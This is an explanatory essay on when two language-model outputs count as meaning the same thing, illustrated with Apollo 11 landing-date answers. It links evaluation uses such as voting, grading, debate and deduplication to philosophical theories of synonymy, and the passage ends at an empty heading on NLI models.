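# Deciding when two AI outputs mean the same thing

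## The decision and where AI research relies on it

People who study AI systems often have to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question in many different wordings. Before anyone can count, grade or compare those answers, a person or a program has to decide which wordings give the same answer. Much work on AI safety and evaluation depends on this decision, though researchers often describe it in only a line or two of an appendix.

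Take the question "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" and six made-up outputs (an output is a piece of text that a model produces in response to a prompt):

- (a) "20 July 1969"
- (b) "July 1969"
- (c) "1969"
- (d) "It touched down on July 20th, 1969, in the Sea of Tranquility"
- (e) "21 July 1969, Indian time"
- (f) "It did not land on 20 July 1969"

The lunar module landed in the Sea of Tranquility, according to NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview*, at 4:17 p.m. Eastern Daylight Time on 20 July, according to NASA's *July 20, 1969*. In India it was 1:47 a.m. on 21 July. A listener who followed the landing by radio there recalls, in Outlook India's *Eagle Has Landed*, that it was past midnight. So (a) to (e) are all true, and (f) is false unless one uses the date in India.

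The number of different answers depends on what they are used for. For someone checking whether the landing met President Kennedy's deadline of the end of the 1960s, (a) to (e) are all the same answer. For someone setting the date of an anniversary, who needs the exact day, (a) and (d) are the same, (b) and (c) are not specific enough, and (e) gives a different date, although it fits the same moment.

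Published work also draws the line in different places. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to when Barack Obama was born. Standard grading, however, compares an output with answers at a single level of detail. The useful level depends on the question. An older paper on automatic question answering, *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, uses the example of George Washington, who died in 1799, in the 18th century and in the second millennium. Only the year, and possibly the century, is a desirable answer to "When did he die?", while "When did he live?" might call for a coarser or finer answer.

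Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, compare each output with a reference answer, which the dataset lists as the correct answer to the question. A bare year passes against a full date, but an output more specific than the reference fails, because the extra detail cannot be checked against the reference. So (b) and (c) pass when (a) is the reference, but (a) fails when (c) is the reference. *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of the languages that groups of AI agents develop, instead instructs the model that compares meanings to count a reading with added detail as a full match, as long as the detail does not contradict or change the claim. By that standard, (a) would presumably pass against (c), and (d) against (a).

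Both rules suit their purposes. Ellinger and Groh want to credit only what can be checked against the reference, while the *GlossoGen* instructions are meant to test whether a decoded message kept its point. The right rule for expressions of doubt also depends on the purpose. The grouping instructions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) put "I think it's Jupiter" together with "Jupiter". This works for counting answers but not for studying whether a model's outputs express doubt when they should.

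### Probabilities attach to strings

The decision is needed because of how language models produce text. A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks tokens at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can yield a different output on every run.

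This procedure doesn't assign probabilities to meanings. A model may divide its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) argues that such a model is uncertain about the wording, but not in any sense that matters. Grouping answers by meaning can also change which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives probability 0.30 to (a), 0.25 to (d), 0.35 to "16 July 1969", which is the day of the launch, and 0.10 to other strings. The most probable string is wrong, but (a) and (d) mean the same thing, and adding their probabilities gives the correct answer 0.55.

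The simplest test of sameness compares characters. It fails on the Apollo answers because no two of the six strings are identical, so it counts six different answers. A looser version, which looks for the reference string anywhere in the output, does worse. If the reference is "20 July 1969", (f) passes because it contains that string, while (d) fails because it has "July 20th, 1969".

Another repair is to write out every acceptable string in advance. The instructions in *MMhops-R1* (2025), a paper on questions that take several steps of reasoning, include examples of such lists. For a holiday on 4 November, the list has six forms, from "4 November" to "11 4", but omits "Nov. 4". For Greece's entry into the European Communities on 1 January 1981, the list includes the year alone and the same date in 1980 and 1982, so two wrong years would pass. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in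 *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that correct answers are hard to list efficiently because many paraphrases can convey the same point.

### Meaning classes and two kinds of error

Exact comparison sorts outputs into groups that do not overlap, which looser tests may not do. It does this because it is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive (every output is the same as itself), symmetric (if one output is the same as a second, the second is the same as the first) and transitive (if one output is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, the first is the same as the third). Any relation with these three properties divides a set into such groups. A meaning class is one of these groups, made up of outputs that a researcher or a program treats as meaning the same thing.

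With classes in hand, one can give meanings the probabilities that the model itself gives only to strings. For a prompt *x* and a meaning class *c*, Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the strings *s* in the class:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

This sum turned 0.30 and 0.25 into 0.55 above. It is also the starting point for semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that theories of meaning are contested, but hold that one can set many of the disputes aside for a specific model and use.

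*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) defines two outputs as equivalent when a function that maps each output to its meaning returns the same value for both. This is an equivalence relation because equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. But nobody has such a function. Many practical methods instead compare two texts at a time, and a pairwise test can break transitivity.

One possible test is that two answers do not contradict each other. Answers (a) and (b) pass, and so do (b) and (f), because a landing on some other day in July 1969 would make both true. But (a) and (f) contradict each other, and a program that merges answers by chaining together pairs that pass would still put all three into one class. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) merges entries from company documents this way, chaining together pairs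 whose similarity score exceeds a threshold.

A grouping method makes a false merge when it treats two outputs with different meanings as the same, and a false split when it treats two outputs with the same meaning as different. If the method has an adjustable threshold, changing it to reduce one error increases the other. In the semiconductor work, a lower threshold would risk treating distinct entries as duplicates, and a higher one would leave more near-duplicates in place.

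Whether a verdict is an error depends on how the answers will be used. Merging (a) with (f) is a false merge for almost anyone, and separating (a) from (d) is nearly always a false split. Merging (a) with (c) is correct if only the year matters, but a false merge if the day matters too. A method's error rate therefore means little unless we know what its users need the answers for.

### Five uses

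Voting is the clearest example. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample several lines of reasoning for one question and keep the most common final answer. For arithmetic, a program can read off the number at the end. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, but suggest that it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two answers agree. *EvidenceRL* (2026) applies voting to free-text medical diagnoses, counting diagnoses together when a similarity score rates their names as close. If the score wrongly matched two different illnesses, their votes would be combined.

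Grading compares an output with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues describe the underlying problem as deciding whether the output belongs to the set of all correct answers. Graders can rarely write out that whole set, so they check the output against one member of it, the reference answer. In answer matching, a language model makes this comparison and is also given the question.

A rewording test asks the same question in several ways to see whether the answer changes, so researchers must decide both whether the questions mean the same thing and whether the answers do. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that many paraphrase studies did not rigorously validate their rewordings, so "meaning drift" in the questions could look like inconsistency in the model. For example, the seemingly harmless rewording of the Apollo question as "When did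 Apollo 11 reach the Moon?" can change the answer, because the spacecraft entered lunar orbit on 19 July. A model that answered "19 July" to that and "20 July" to the original could arguably be right both times. Safety researchers also use rewording tests. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) includes four paraphrases of each request that could serve either harmless or harmful ends, to check whether a model's behaviour stays stable.

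Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI agents each state an answer, then take turns making arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. The agents may open with the same answer, but one agent's win is still the other's loss. If one agent opens with (a) and the other with (e), the judge must choose between two correct answers about a single moment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the experimenters assign the debaters their answers, so whoever prepares the answer choices has to make sure that they differ in meaning.

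Finally, people who build datasets remove duplicates. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, drops queries that closely resemble earlier ones so that near-identical phrasings do not dominate. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a collection of prompts and images for training image generators, warns that a filter based on shared wording may delete prompts that follow one template but ask for different things. Test designers also look for paraphrased test questions in training data, which is the subject of *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model being trained, since two documents that look distinct may give a capable enough model the same training signal.

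| Use | Texts compared | Effect of a false merge | Effect of a false split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over samples | Two answers to one question | Different answers pool their votes; the model looks too certain | One answer's votes scatter and a rival can win; the model looks too uncertain |
| Grading | Output and reference answer | A wrong answer earns credit | A right answer loses credit |
| Rewording test: questions | Original and reworded question | A fair change of answer looks like inconsistency | A valid rewording drops out of the test |
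| Rewording test: answers | Answers to the two wordings | A real change of answer goes uncounted | A change of phrasing counts as a change of answer |
| Debate | The two debaters' answers | A real disagreement never reaches the judge | The judge picks a winner where there is no dispute |
| Removing duplicates: one dataset | Two items in it | A distinct item disappears | A repeated item counts more than once |
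| Removing duplicates: training against test | Training text and test question | Harmless training text disappears | A reworded test question stays in training and can inflate the score |

In grading, the two errors push the score in opposite directions and can cancel, so a benchmark's average may look sound even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The errors may not cancel equally for every model. If a grader tends to reject long answers like (d), a wordy model loses more credit than an equally accurate terse one. In voting, false splits cause false alarms for anyone who treats widely scattered answers as a warning of unreliability. False merges suppress that warning, which is usually the more serious mistake where safety is at stake.

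### Four families of method

Liang and colleagues list three ways to decide sameness for free text, and Chandak and colleagues describe a fourth that suits mathematics:

- Natural language inference (NLI) models test whether each text entails the other, meaning that one must be true whenever the other is.
- Embeddings represent each text as a list of numbers, and a program treats texts as the same when their lists lie close together.
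- LLM judges are large language models that researchers prompt for a verdict, for instance on whether two answers to a question agree.
- Rule-based verifiers extract an answer, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the reference by fixed rules.

Researchers also combine LLM judges with natural language inference (NLI) models. Faghih and colleagues keep a reworded question only if an LLM judge classifies it as asking for exactly the same information as the original and an NLI model predicts entailment in both directions.

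## What it takes for two sentences to mean the same

An NLI model or an LLM judge can be wrong about whether two outputs mean the same thing only if there is a standard for sameness of meaning. Philosophers have proposed several standards since the logician Gottlob Frege raised the problem in the late nineteenth century, but they still disagree about which is right, or whether any is. The standard a researcher adopts, knowingly or not, determines whether two outputs go into the same meaning class.

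### Truth values and truth conditions

The loosest proposal is that two sentences mean the same if they have the same truth value (both true or both false). Answer (a), "20 July 1969", would then mean the same as (e), "21 July 1969, Indian time", but also the same as "Paris is in France". Nobody defends this as an account of meaning, although a grader who records only "right" or "wrong" keeps only the truth value of each answer.

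The counterpart of truth value for a word or phrase is its extension, the set of things it is true of. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may well be true of exactly the same animals but don't mean the same.

Truth conditions are stricter. They are the circumstances in which a sentence would be true, and philosophers usually model them with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. If |A| is the set of worlds in which A is true, then A and B have the same truth conditions when

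$$|A| = |B|$$

This holds exactly when each sentence entails the other, so mutual entailment serves as a working test. Answers (a) and (e) fail it. If the module had landed at 10 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time on 20 July, it would have been 7:30 p.m. on the same day in India, so (a) would have been true and (e) false. The heart and kidney phrases fail too, since an animal could have had one organ without the other.

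Now compare "The tile is an equilateral triangle", which means that its sides are equal, with "The tile is an equiangular triangle", which means that its angles are equal. In ordinary plane geometry, a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, so no possible tile makes one sentence true and the other false. The two sentences therefore have the same truth conditions, but one is about sides and the other about angles, and it takes a proof to infer one from the other.

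### The argument about mathematical truths

The trouble with the tile spreads to the whole of mathematics:

1. Two sentences mean the same if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds.
2. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so it is true in every possible world.
3. "7 + 5 = 12" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are both mathematical truths, so each is true in every possible world.
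4. They are therefore true in exactly the same worlds, and by premise 1 they mean the same.

Step 3 would work equally well with any other two mathematical truths. By the same reasoning, all mathematical falsehoods mean the same thing. For example, "7 + 5 = 11" and "7 + 5 = 13" are both false in every possible world. A program that grouped answers strictly by truth conditions would pool the votes for every wrong answer to a sum.

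If believing something is just a relation between a person and a set of possible worlds, then anyone who believes one mathematical truth believes them all. Berto and Hornischer (2023), in *Cognitive synonymy*, describe this as the problem of logical omniscience.

Few philosophers would give up premise 2, so the dispute is about premise 1. Timothy Williamson accepts premise 1 and holds that the tile sentences have the same content. In his view, they seem to differ because people grasp that content under different "guises" and judge sameness by fallible rules of thumb. Berto (2025), in *Saying the Same Thing*, replies that we can produce any number of sentences that are true in the same worlds but say different things, including cases where guises make no relevant difference to how people think. Accounts that draw finer distinctions than possible worlds allow are called hyperintensional.

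One such account adds subject matter to truth conditions, so two sentences mean the same only if they are true in the same worlds and are about the same things. A sentence about sums therefore can't mean the same as one about triangles. Berto and Hornischer borrow the example of King William III, who could believe that England would avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear weapons. "England can avoid war" is true in exactly the same worlds as "England can avoid war, and either England can avoid war or France can build nuclear weapons", but William could believe only the shorter one. Subject matter is less help in telling the two wrong sums apart, because both seem to be about what 7 and 5 add up to.

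Another account adds impossible worlds, including some where 7 + 5 is 11. This can distinguish any two sentences, and Berto and Hornischer object that it distinguishes too many. With no restriction on the worlds, any two different sentences have different contents, so comparing contents gives the same result as comparing strings.

### Structure, and Mates's puzzle

In 1947, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed looking at how sentences are put together. *Mates and the hierarchy* (Rattan and Durand, 2022) quotes the definition, under which two sentences are intensionally isomorphic if they have the same construction and each part of one is equivalent to the corresponding part of the other. The equivalence has to follow from the rules of the language, so having the same extension is not enough.

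The tile sentences fail this test even though they have the same truth conditions. "Equilateral" and "equiangular" are not equivalent by themselves, since a rhombus can have equal sides and unequal angles, and a rectangle can have equal angles and unequal sides. The two wrong sums also fail the test, because "11" and "13" name different numbers.

But for most practical purposes, the test counts too many sentences as different in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues treat "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as a plain case of one meaning in two wordings. Yet the pair fails the test, because the parts are in different places and "Paris" is not equivalent to "France's capital", since France could have had another capital. The logician Alonzo Church proposed a similarly strict relation, which according to *Cognition and Recognition* allows little more than replacing parts of a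 sentence with simple synonyms.

"Lawyers are rich" and "Attorneys are rich" pass, if "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms. In 1950 Benson Mates found a problem even here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* presents it with sentences much like these:

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are rich believes that lawyers are rich.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are rich believes that attorneys are rich.

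The sentences have the same construction and equivalent parts, so they should have the same meaning and therefore the same truth value. But the one that repeats "lawyers" is surely true, while the one with "attorneys" is false if even one person has the doubt, and some philosophers do. Mates pointed out that the argument works against any account of synonymy, not just Carnap's. Hilary Putnam, who used "Greeks" and "Hellenes", observed that the argument, taken at face value, implies that no two different terms are synonyms.

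Church replied with a translation. If another language has only one word for both "lawyer" and "attorney", the two sentences have the same translation, which cannot be both true and false. Church concluded that people who claim to doubt the "attorneys" sentence actually doubt whether the English word "attorney" applies to everyone the word "lawyer" applies to. Tyler Burge objected that this doubt leads back to the original one, since it is a truism that "attorney" applies to attorneys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers for Church that this truism doesn't help someone who doesn't know what "attorney" means.

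Rattan and Durand instead accept that the sentences differ in truth value and conclude that synonymy comes in several strengths. "Greeks" and "Hellenes" can share their ordinary meaning and still differ in reports about what people think others believe. The puzzle can arise even if everyone understands both words, as long as someone thinks that someone else might not.

Mates's sentences involve doubts about other people's beliefs, so they are less of a problem for sorting answers. If the question is what somebody does for a living, "a lawyer" and "an attorney" can still be the same answer, even if the words are not interchangeable in every English sentence.

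### Frege's test

Frege's own problem was about names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. In *Leverage*, Yablo asks how "Hesperus = Phosphorus" can be more informative than "Hesperus = Hesperus" when both say of one object that it is identical to itself. Frege answered that the names have the same reference but different senses, where a sense is roughly the way a name presents what it refers to.

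Two sentences differ in sense exactly when a rational person could accept one and doubt the other. Rattan and Durand add an exception for people who only partly understand what they are considering. A student who knows the words but has not seen the proof can accept that the tile is an equilateral triangle and doubt that it is equiangular. The sentences therefore differ in sense, though they have the same truth conditions.

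Frege's test is often stricter than Carnap's but sometimes looser, so the criteria do not form a single scale from loose to strict. Many philosophers since Saul Kripke have held that a name refers to the same thing in every possible world. On that view, if equivalence means agreement in every possible world, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" have the same structure and equivalent parts, so they pass Carnap's test. They fail Frege's because a rational person could accept one and doubt the other. (Carnap would have denied that the names are equivalent, because people needed astronomy to discover that they name one planet.) "Lucy is a lawyer and a chess player" and "Lucy is a chess player and a lawyer" fail Carnap's test because they do not match part for part, but they pass Frege's because nobody who understands "and" could accept one and doubt the other.

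Frege's test also counts two sentences as meaning the same when both are too obvious to doubt. Berto and Hornischer's example is "2 is a number" and "Triangles have three angles". Most competent speakers could not rationally reject either, but only the second is about triangles.

The exception for partial understanding causes more trouble. Someone who thinks "attorney" means a law student may accept that lawyers are rich but doubt that attorneys are. It seems right to excuse this doubt as a misunderstanding of the word. But we could also say that the student who doubts that the tile has equal angles only partly understands "equilateral triangle". To decide whether that is so, we must already know which facts about triangles belong to the meaning of the phrase, which is close to what the test was supposed to reveal.

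### Goodman's argument that no two expressions are synonymous

The philosopher Nelson Goodman distrusted senses and wanted a criterion that used only extensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates the obstacle with "unicorn" and "centaur", which differ in meaning but have the same extension because neither is true of anything. In 1949, Goodman proposed comparing the extensions of compounds as well. Unicorn-pictures exist, and most of them are not centaur-pictures, so "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" have different extensions. Goodman called the extension of a term by itself its primary extension and the extensions of its compounds its secondary extensions. For him, two terms have the same meaning if and only if all their primary and secondary extensions match.

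Two different sentences never mean the same, because no two terms do. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is true of nobody, but the phrase itself exists, and it is a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description. So "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" apply to different phrases, and "bachelor" and "unmarried man" therefore differ in meaning. We can build such a phrase for any two terms.

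The trick seems to depend on wording rather than meaning. Quine discusses a simpler case, in which "bachelor" has fewer than ten letters and "unmarried man" does not. Nobody would count that as a difference in meaning. Goodman, however, concluded that meanings are only ever more or less alike. On his view, two terms are close in meaning if the compounds that separate them are all uninteresting, so "bachelor" is closer to "unmarried man" than "unicorn" is to "centaur". Someone must then decide which differences are interesting, and people with different purposes may decide differently.

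### Quine's circle

Quine's attack started from analytic truth, meaning truth that depends on meanings alone and not on facts. "No bachelor is married" is the standard example. Quine tried to explain what makes it analytic and kept arriving at terms that needed the same explanation:

1. **Analyticity from synonymy.** "No unmarried man is married" is a logical truth, which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" turns into it if one replaces "bachelor" with its synonym. So a sentence is analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a logical truth. But what are synonyms?
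2. **Synonymy from definition.** A dictionary lists "unmarried man" under "bachelor" because people already use the two as synonyms, so the dictionary cannot be what makes them so. Definition creates synonymy only when somebody introduces a new abbreviation.
3. **Synonymy from interchange.** Perhaps two terms are synonyms if swapping them never changes the truth value of a sentence, leaving aside quotation. In a language that can only describe which things are which, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would pass, provided that they are true of the same animals. The test is too weak.
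4. **Interchange with necessity.** Add the word "necessarily" to the language. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, and it stays true if "unmarried men" replaces the second "bachelors". The same swap with hearts and kidneys produces a falsehood. Now the test is strong enough.
5. **Necessity from analyticity.** But Quine takes "necessarily" to give a true sentence only when one attaches it to an analytic one. To understand the word, one must already understand "analytic", which is where the explanation began.

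Quine compares the argument to "a closed curve in space". Artificial languages don't solve the problem either. A logician can list the sentences that count as analytic in one invented language, but anyone can list sentences for any purpose. The list doesn't explain what makes a sentence analytic in general.

Another proposal is that two sentences mean the same if the same experiences would confirm or disconfirm them. Quine objects that experience does not test sentences one at a time. When an observation conflicts with what people believe, they can keep believing any one sentence by giving up others.

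Step 5 is probably the weakest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes that philosophers have in some contexts used "analytic truth" and "necessary truth" interchangeably. Logicians have since developed theories of necessity that do not mention analyticity, and Berto and Hornischer think this makes Quine's worry less pressing. But breaking the circle this way gives only sameness of truth conditions. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" are also interchangeable after "necessarily", so the problem with mathematics returns.

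### The indeterminacy of translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine argued that even complete evidence about how people speak would not settle what they mean. In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist can find out which stimulations prompt a speaker to assent to "Gavagai?". The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quine, Willard Van Orman* calls these stimulations the sentence's stimulus meaning. Two sentences are stimulus-synonymous for a community if they have the same stimulus meaning for nearly every speaker.

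But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The same stimulations would prompt assent to all three. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after translating the local words for "same" and "one". A rival translator can interpret those words differently to make everything fit. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

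If this is right, there would be no fact about whether some pairs of sentences mean the same, so more evidence would not help graders and researchers decide.

### Grice and Strawson's reply

Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, argue that Quine showed much less than he claimed. They point out that people who use the word "analytic" mostly agree about where to apply it, even in new cases. Agreement over such an open-ended range of cases is enough to show that the word marks a real distinction, even if nobody can define it. The same goes for "means the same as". Someone who says that "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man", but that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning, seems to be pointing out a real difference between the two pairs.

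They also argue that we can't give up synonymy without giving up meaning. If a sentence means something, we can ask what it means. Two sentences are then synonymous if and only if every true answer to that question about one is also a true answer about the other.

Finally, Grice and Strawson think Quine sets the standard of explanation too high. Quine seems to want a strict definition of "analytic" that uses none of the related terms. By that standard "morally wrong" would be senseless, since people explain it with words like "blameworthy". Grice and Strawson offer an informal explanation instead. Suppose a neighbour says their three-year-old child understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We would not believe it, but we would know what to expect if it were true, and a sufficiently impressive child could change our minds. If the neighbour said the child was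 an adult, and meant it literally, we would not understand the claim.

The appeal to agreement is persuasive for ordinary paraphrase and translation, which people do and correct all the time, but less so for "analytic". In a 1947 letter, Goodman complained that he could not tell whether a given sentence is analytic "because I haven't even implicit criteria". Grice and Strawson also admit that philosophers might agree because they share a mistaken theory, though they think Quine has to show this.

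The definition based on the question "What does it mean?" does not help with hard cases. To know whether "It means that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969" is a true answer about (d), which also mentions the Sea of Tranquility, one would first have to decide whether the extra detail matters. Grice and Strawson admit that the definition clarifies nothing and is only there to show what a sceptic would have to give up. But a sceptic may have to give up less than they suggest. A follower of Quine could accept that sentences have meanings and that many pairs are clearly alike in meaning, while denying that every pair has a correct verdict.

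The example of the child has a similar weakness. Perhaps the belief that three-year-olds are not adults is just much harder to give up than the belief that they cannot understand Russell, and the difference is only one of degree. Grice and Strawson respond that we can give up a sentence either by deciding that it is false or by changing what its words mean. That seems right in clear cases, but they allow that there may be other cases, perhaps in science, where it is pointless to ask which has happened.

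They also answer the point about experience by suggesting that two statements could count as synonymous if, given the same assumptions about other statements, any experience that confirms or disconfirms one does the same for the other to the same degree. This accommodates Quine's claim that sentences are not tested alone. But if no experience bears on either "7 + 5 = 12" or the theorem about triangles, the two again count as synonymous.

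The reply counters the claim that sameness of meaning is an illusion, but it gives no rule for pairs on which competent speakers disagree. People who label pairs of outputs therefore have reason to trust the labels on which careful annotators agree and to be wary of forcing a single label on the other pairs.

### What truth conditions leave out

Quine set aside differences in association and poetic quality, remarking that no two expressions are alike in those respects. Many of these differences matter to someone reading a model's output.

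"Some of the tests passed" and "Some, and possibly all, of the tests passed" have the same truth conditions on the usual analysis, but the shorter sentence suggests that some tests failed. Grice called such suggestions implicatures, meaning things a speaker conveys without literally stating them. Because of them, an output can be true and still mislead. The order of clauses can also suggest something. Berto and Hornischer contrast "Lucy went to the hospital and got sick" with "Lucy got sick and went to the hospital". Only the first suggests that she got sick after going to the hospital, which could matter in deciding whether the hospital is to blame.

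Emphasis affects which question a sentence answers. "*Armstrong* stepped onto the Moon first" answers "Who was first?", while "Armstrong stepped onto the Moon *first*" answers a question about Armstrong's place in the order. Sentences with the same truth conditions can also differ in tone. Frege's example was "dog" and "cur", which can refer to the same animal, though "cur" expresses contempt.

How a speaker presents a fact can also affect decisions. "Of 100 patients, 90 survive" and "Of 100 patients, 10 die" are true in the same circumstances, but Berto and Hornischer cite psychological research in which people believe and choose differently when equivalent claims are framed differently. A grader could therefore judge two medical answers to be the same even though a patient might respond to them differently.

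Hedging, by contrast, can change a sentence's truth conditions without changing the answer it gives. Taken literally, "I think it's Jupiter" is about the speaker's opinion, so it could be true even if the planet is Saturn, when "It's Jupiter" would be false. Someone who is only counting answers would still count the two as the same. So truth conditions can miss differences that matter for one purpose and draw distinctions that don't matter for another.

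### Approximate paraphrase

Computational linguists have mostly stopped looking for strict synonymy. In *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy accept pairs with approximately the same meaning and call them quasi-paraphrases. Since approximate sameness is hard to define, they list 25 kinds of change that produce such pairs. Changing from active to passive normally preserves truth conditions, but replacing a specific term with a more general one, or a number with a nearby number, does not. By that standard, "July 1969" and "1969" could be paraphrases.

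Approximate sameness describes how people rephrase things, but it is not transitive. Berto and Hornischer describe a series of algebraic equations in which each step is trivial, but the step from the first equation to the last is far from trivial. Small changes in meaning add up in the same way, so approximate sameness does not sort sentences into classes by meaning.

There is a further difficulty, which the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proved in 2008. Suppose that some relation of similarity in meaning satisfies these conditions, for a language with "not", "and" and "or":

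- Every sentence is similar to itself, and similarity works in both directions.
- A chain of similar sentences, perhaps a very long one, connects any two sentences.
- No logical truth is similar to a contradiction.
- Combining similar sentences gives similar results: if A is similar to B, and C to D, then "A and C" is similar to "B and D", and likewise for "or" and "not".

No relation can satisfy all these conditions. The proof starts with a chain of sentences, each similar to the next, that leads from a logical truth to a contradiction. The rule about combining sentences allows a shorter chain whose ends are logically equivalent to the old ones. Repeating this step eventually gives a logical truth directly similar to a contradiction, which the conditions rule out. Leitgeb concluded that either similarity of meaning is a hopeless notion or the rule about combining sentences has to change.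 Without that rule, a program that compares long answers piece by piece cannot assume that near matches between the pieces make the whole answers nearly the same.

### Sameness relative to a question

Another weaker notion keeps transitivity. It builds on the account of subject matter that Berto and Hornischer take from David Lewis and Stephen Yablo. The question "How many stars are there?" divides the possible worlds into cells, with all the worlds that have no stars in one cell, all those with one star in the next, and so on. An answer rules out some cells and leaves others open. For a question *Q* and an answer *A*, the open cells are

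$$Q(A) = \{c \in Q : c \cap |A| \neq \varnothing\}$$

Two answers are the same relative to *Q* if they leave the same cells open, or, less formally, if they settle the question in the same way:

$$A \sim_Q B \iff Q(A) = Q(B)$$

Here is how the six Apollo answers fare with two questions, if all dates except the one in (e) are in Eastern Daylight Time:

| Answer | Did it land before 1970? | On which day did it land, Eastern time? |
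|---|---|---|
| (a) "20 July 1969" | Yes | 20 July 1969 |
| (b) "July 1969" | Yes | Any day in July 1969 |
| (c) "1969" | Yes | Any day in 1969 |
| (d) 20 July, in the Sea of Tranquility | Yes | 20 July 1969 |
| (e) "21 July 1969, Indian time" | Yes | 20 or 21 July 1969 |
| (f) "It did not land on 20 July 1969" | Yes or no | Any day except 20 July 1969 |

Answers that share an entry in a column are in the same class, so the two questions reproduce the groupings that suited Kennedy's deadline and the anniversary. Answer (e) is consistent with two days because 21 July in India began at 2:30 p.m. on 20 July in the eastern United States.

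The method ignores everything that is irrelevant to the question. This is useful when the extra material is harmless, as in (d). But an answer that gave the right day and placed the landing in the Ocean of Storms would also count as equivalent to (a), so the grouping would hide a false statement. Mathematics needs a different kind of cell. Since 7 + 5 is 12 in every possible world, the question "What is 7 + 5?" does not divide the worlds. The cells have to be the candidate answers 11, 12, 13 and so on, with a rule for which expressions name which number.

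This doesn't answer Quine in principle, but it reduces how much one has to explain. To say that "Paul is a bachelor" settles whether Paul is married, one has to say that no possible world contains a married bachelor, which brings back the notions in Quine's circle. Quine objected that a list of analytic sentences for one artificial language doesn't explain analyticity in general. Someone grading answers to one question doesn't need that general explanation. A list of the possible answers and a rule for which outputs count as which would be enough, and other people can check whether they would apply the rule in the same way.

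Quine's point about experience still applies, because an answer settles a question only with the help of other beliefs. "Four days after the launch" is the same answer as (a) only for a reader who knows that Apollo 11 launched on 16 July. Grice and Strawson's revised account of synonymy suggests holding such assumptions fixed. Question writers would then have to decide which facts a reader may take for granted, as well as how precise an answer has to be.

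They would also have to keep to the same question throughout. Berto and Hornischer show that sameness is transitive if it means playing the same role across a fixed set of contexts, but may not be if the set changes from pair to pair. Suppose a judge asks only about the month when comparing (a) with (b), and only about the year when comparing (b) with (c). Both pairs pass, so a program that chains the verdicts would put "20 July 1969" and "1969" in one class, even if the person using the results needed to know the month.

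## Entailment in both directions, and semantic entropy

A program can apply the truth-condition standard by testing for mutual entailment. Under this test, two answers to a question mean the same if each entails the other. Linguists had linked paraphrase to entailment since the 1960s, and in 2023 Kuhn and colleagues applied the test to grouping sampled answers.

The test has to include the question. "Paris" alone is neither true nor false, so it entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris", and each entails the other.

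### How an NLI model reaches a verdict

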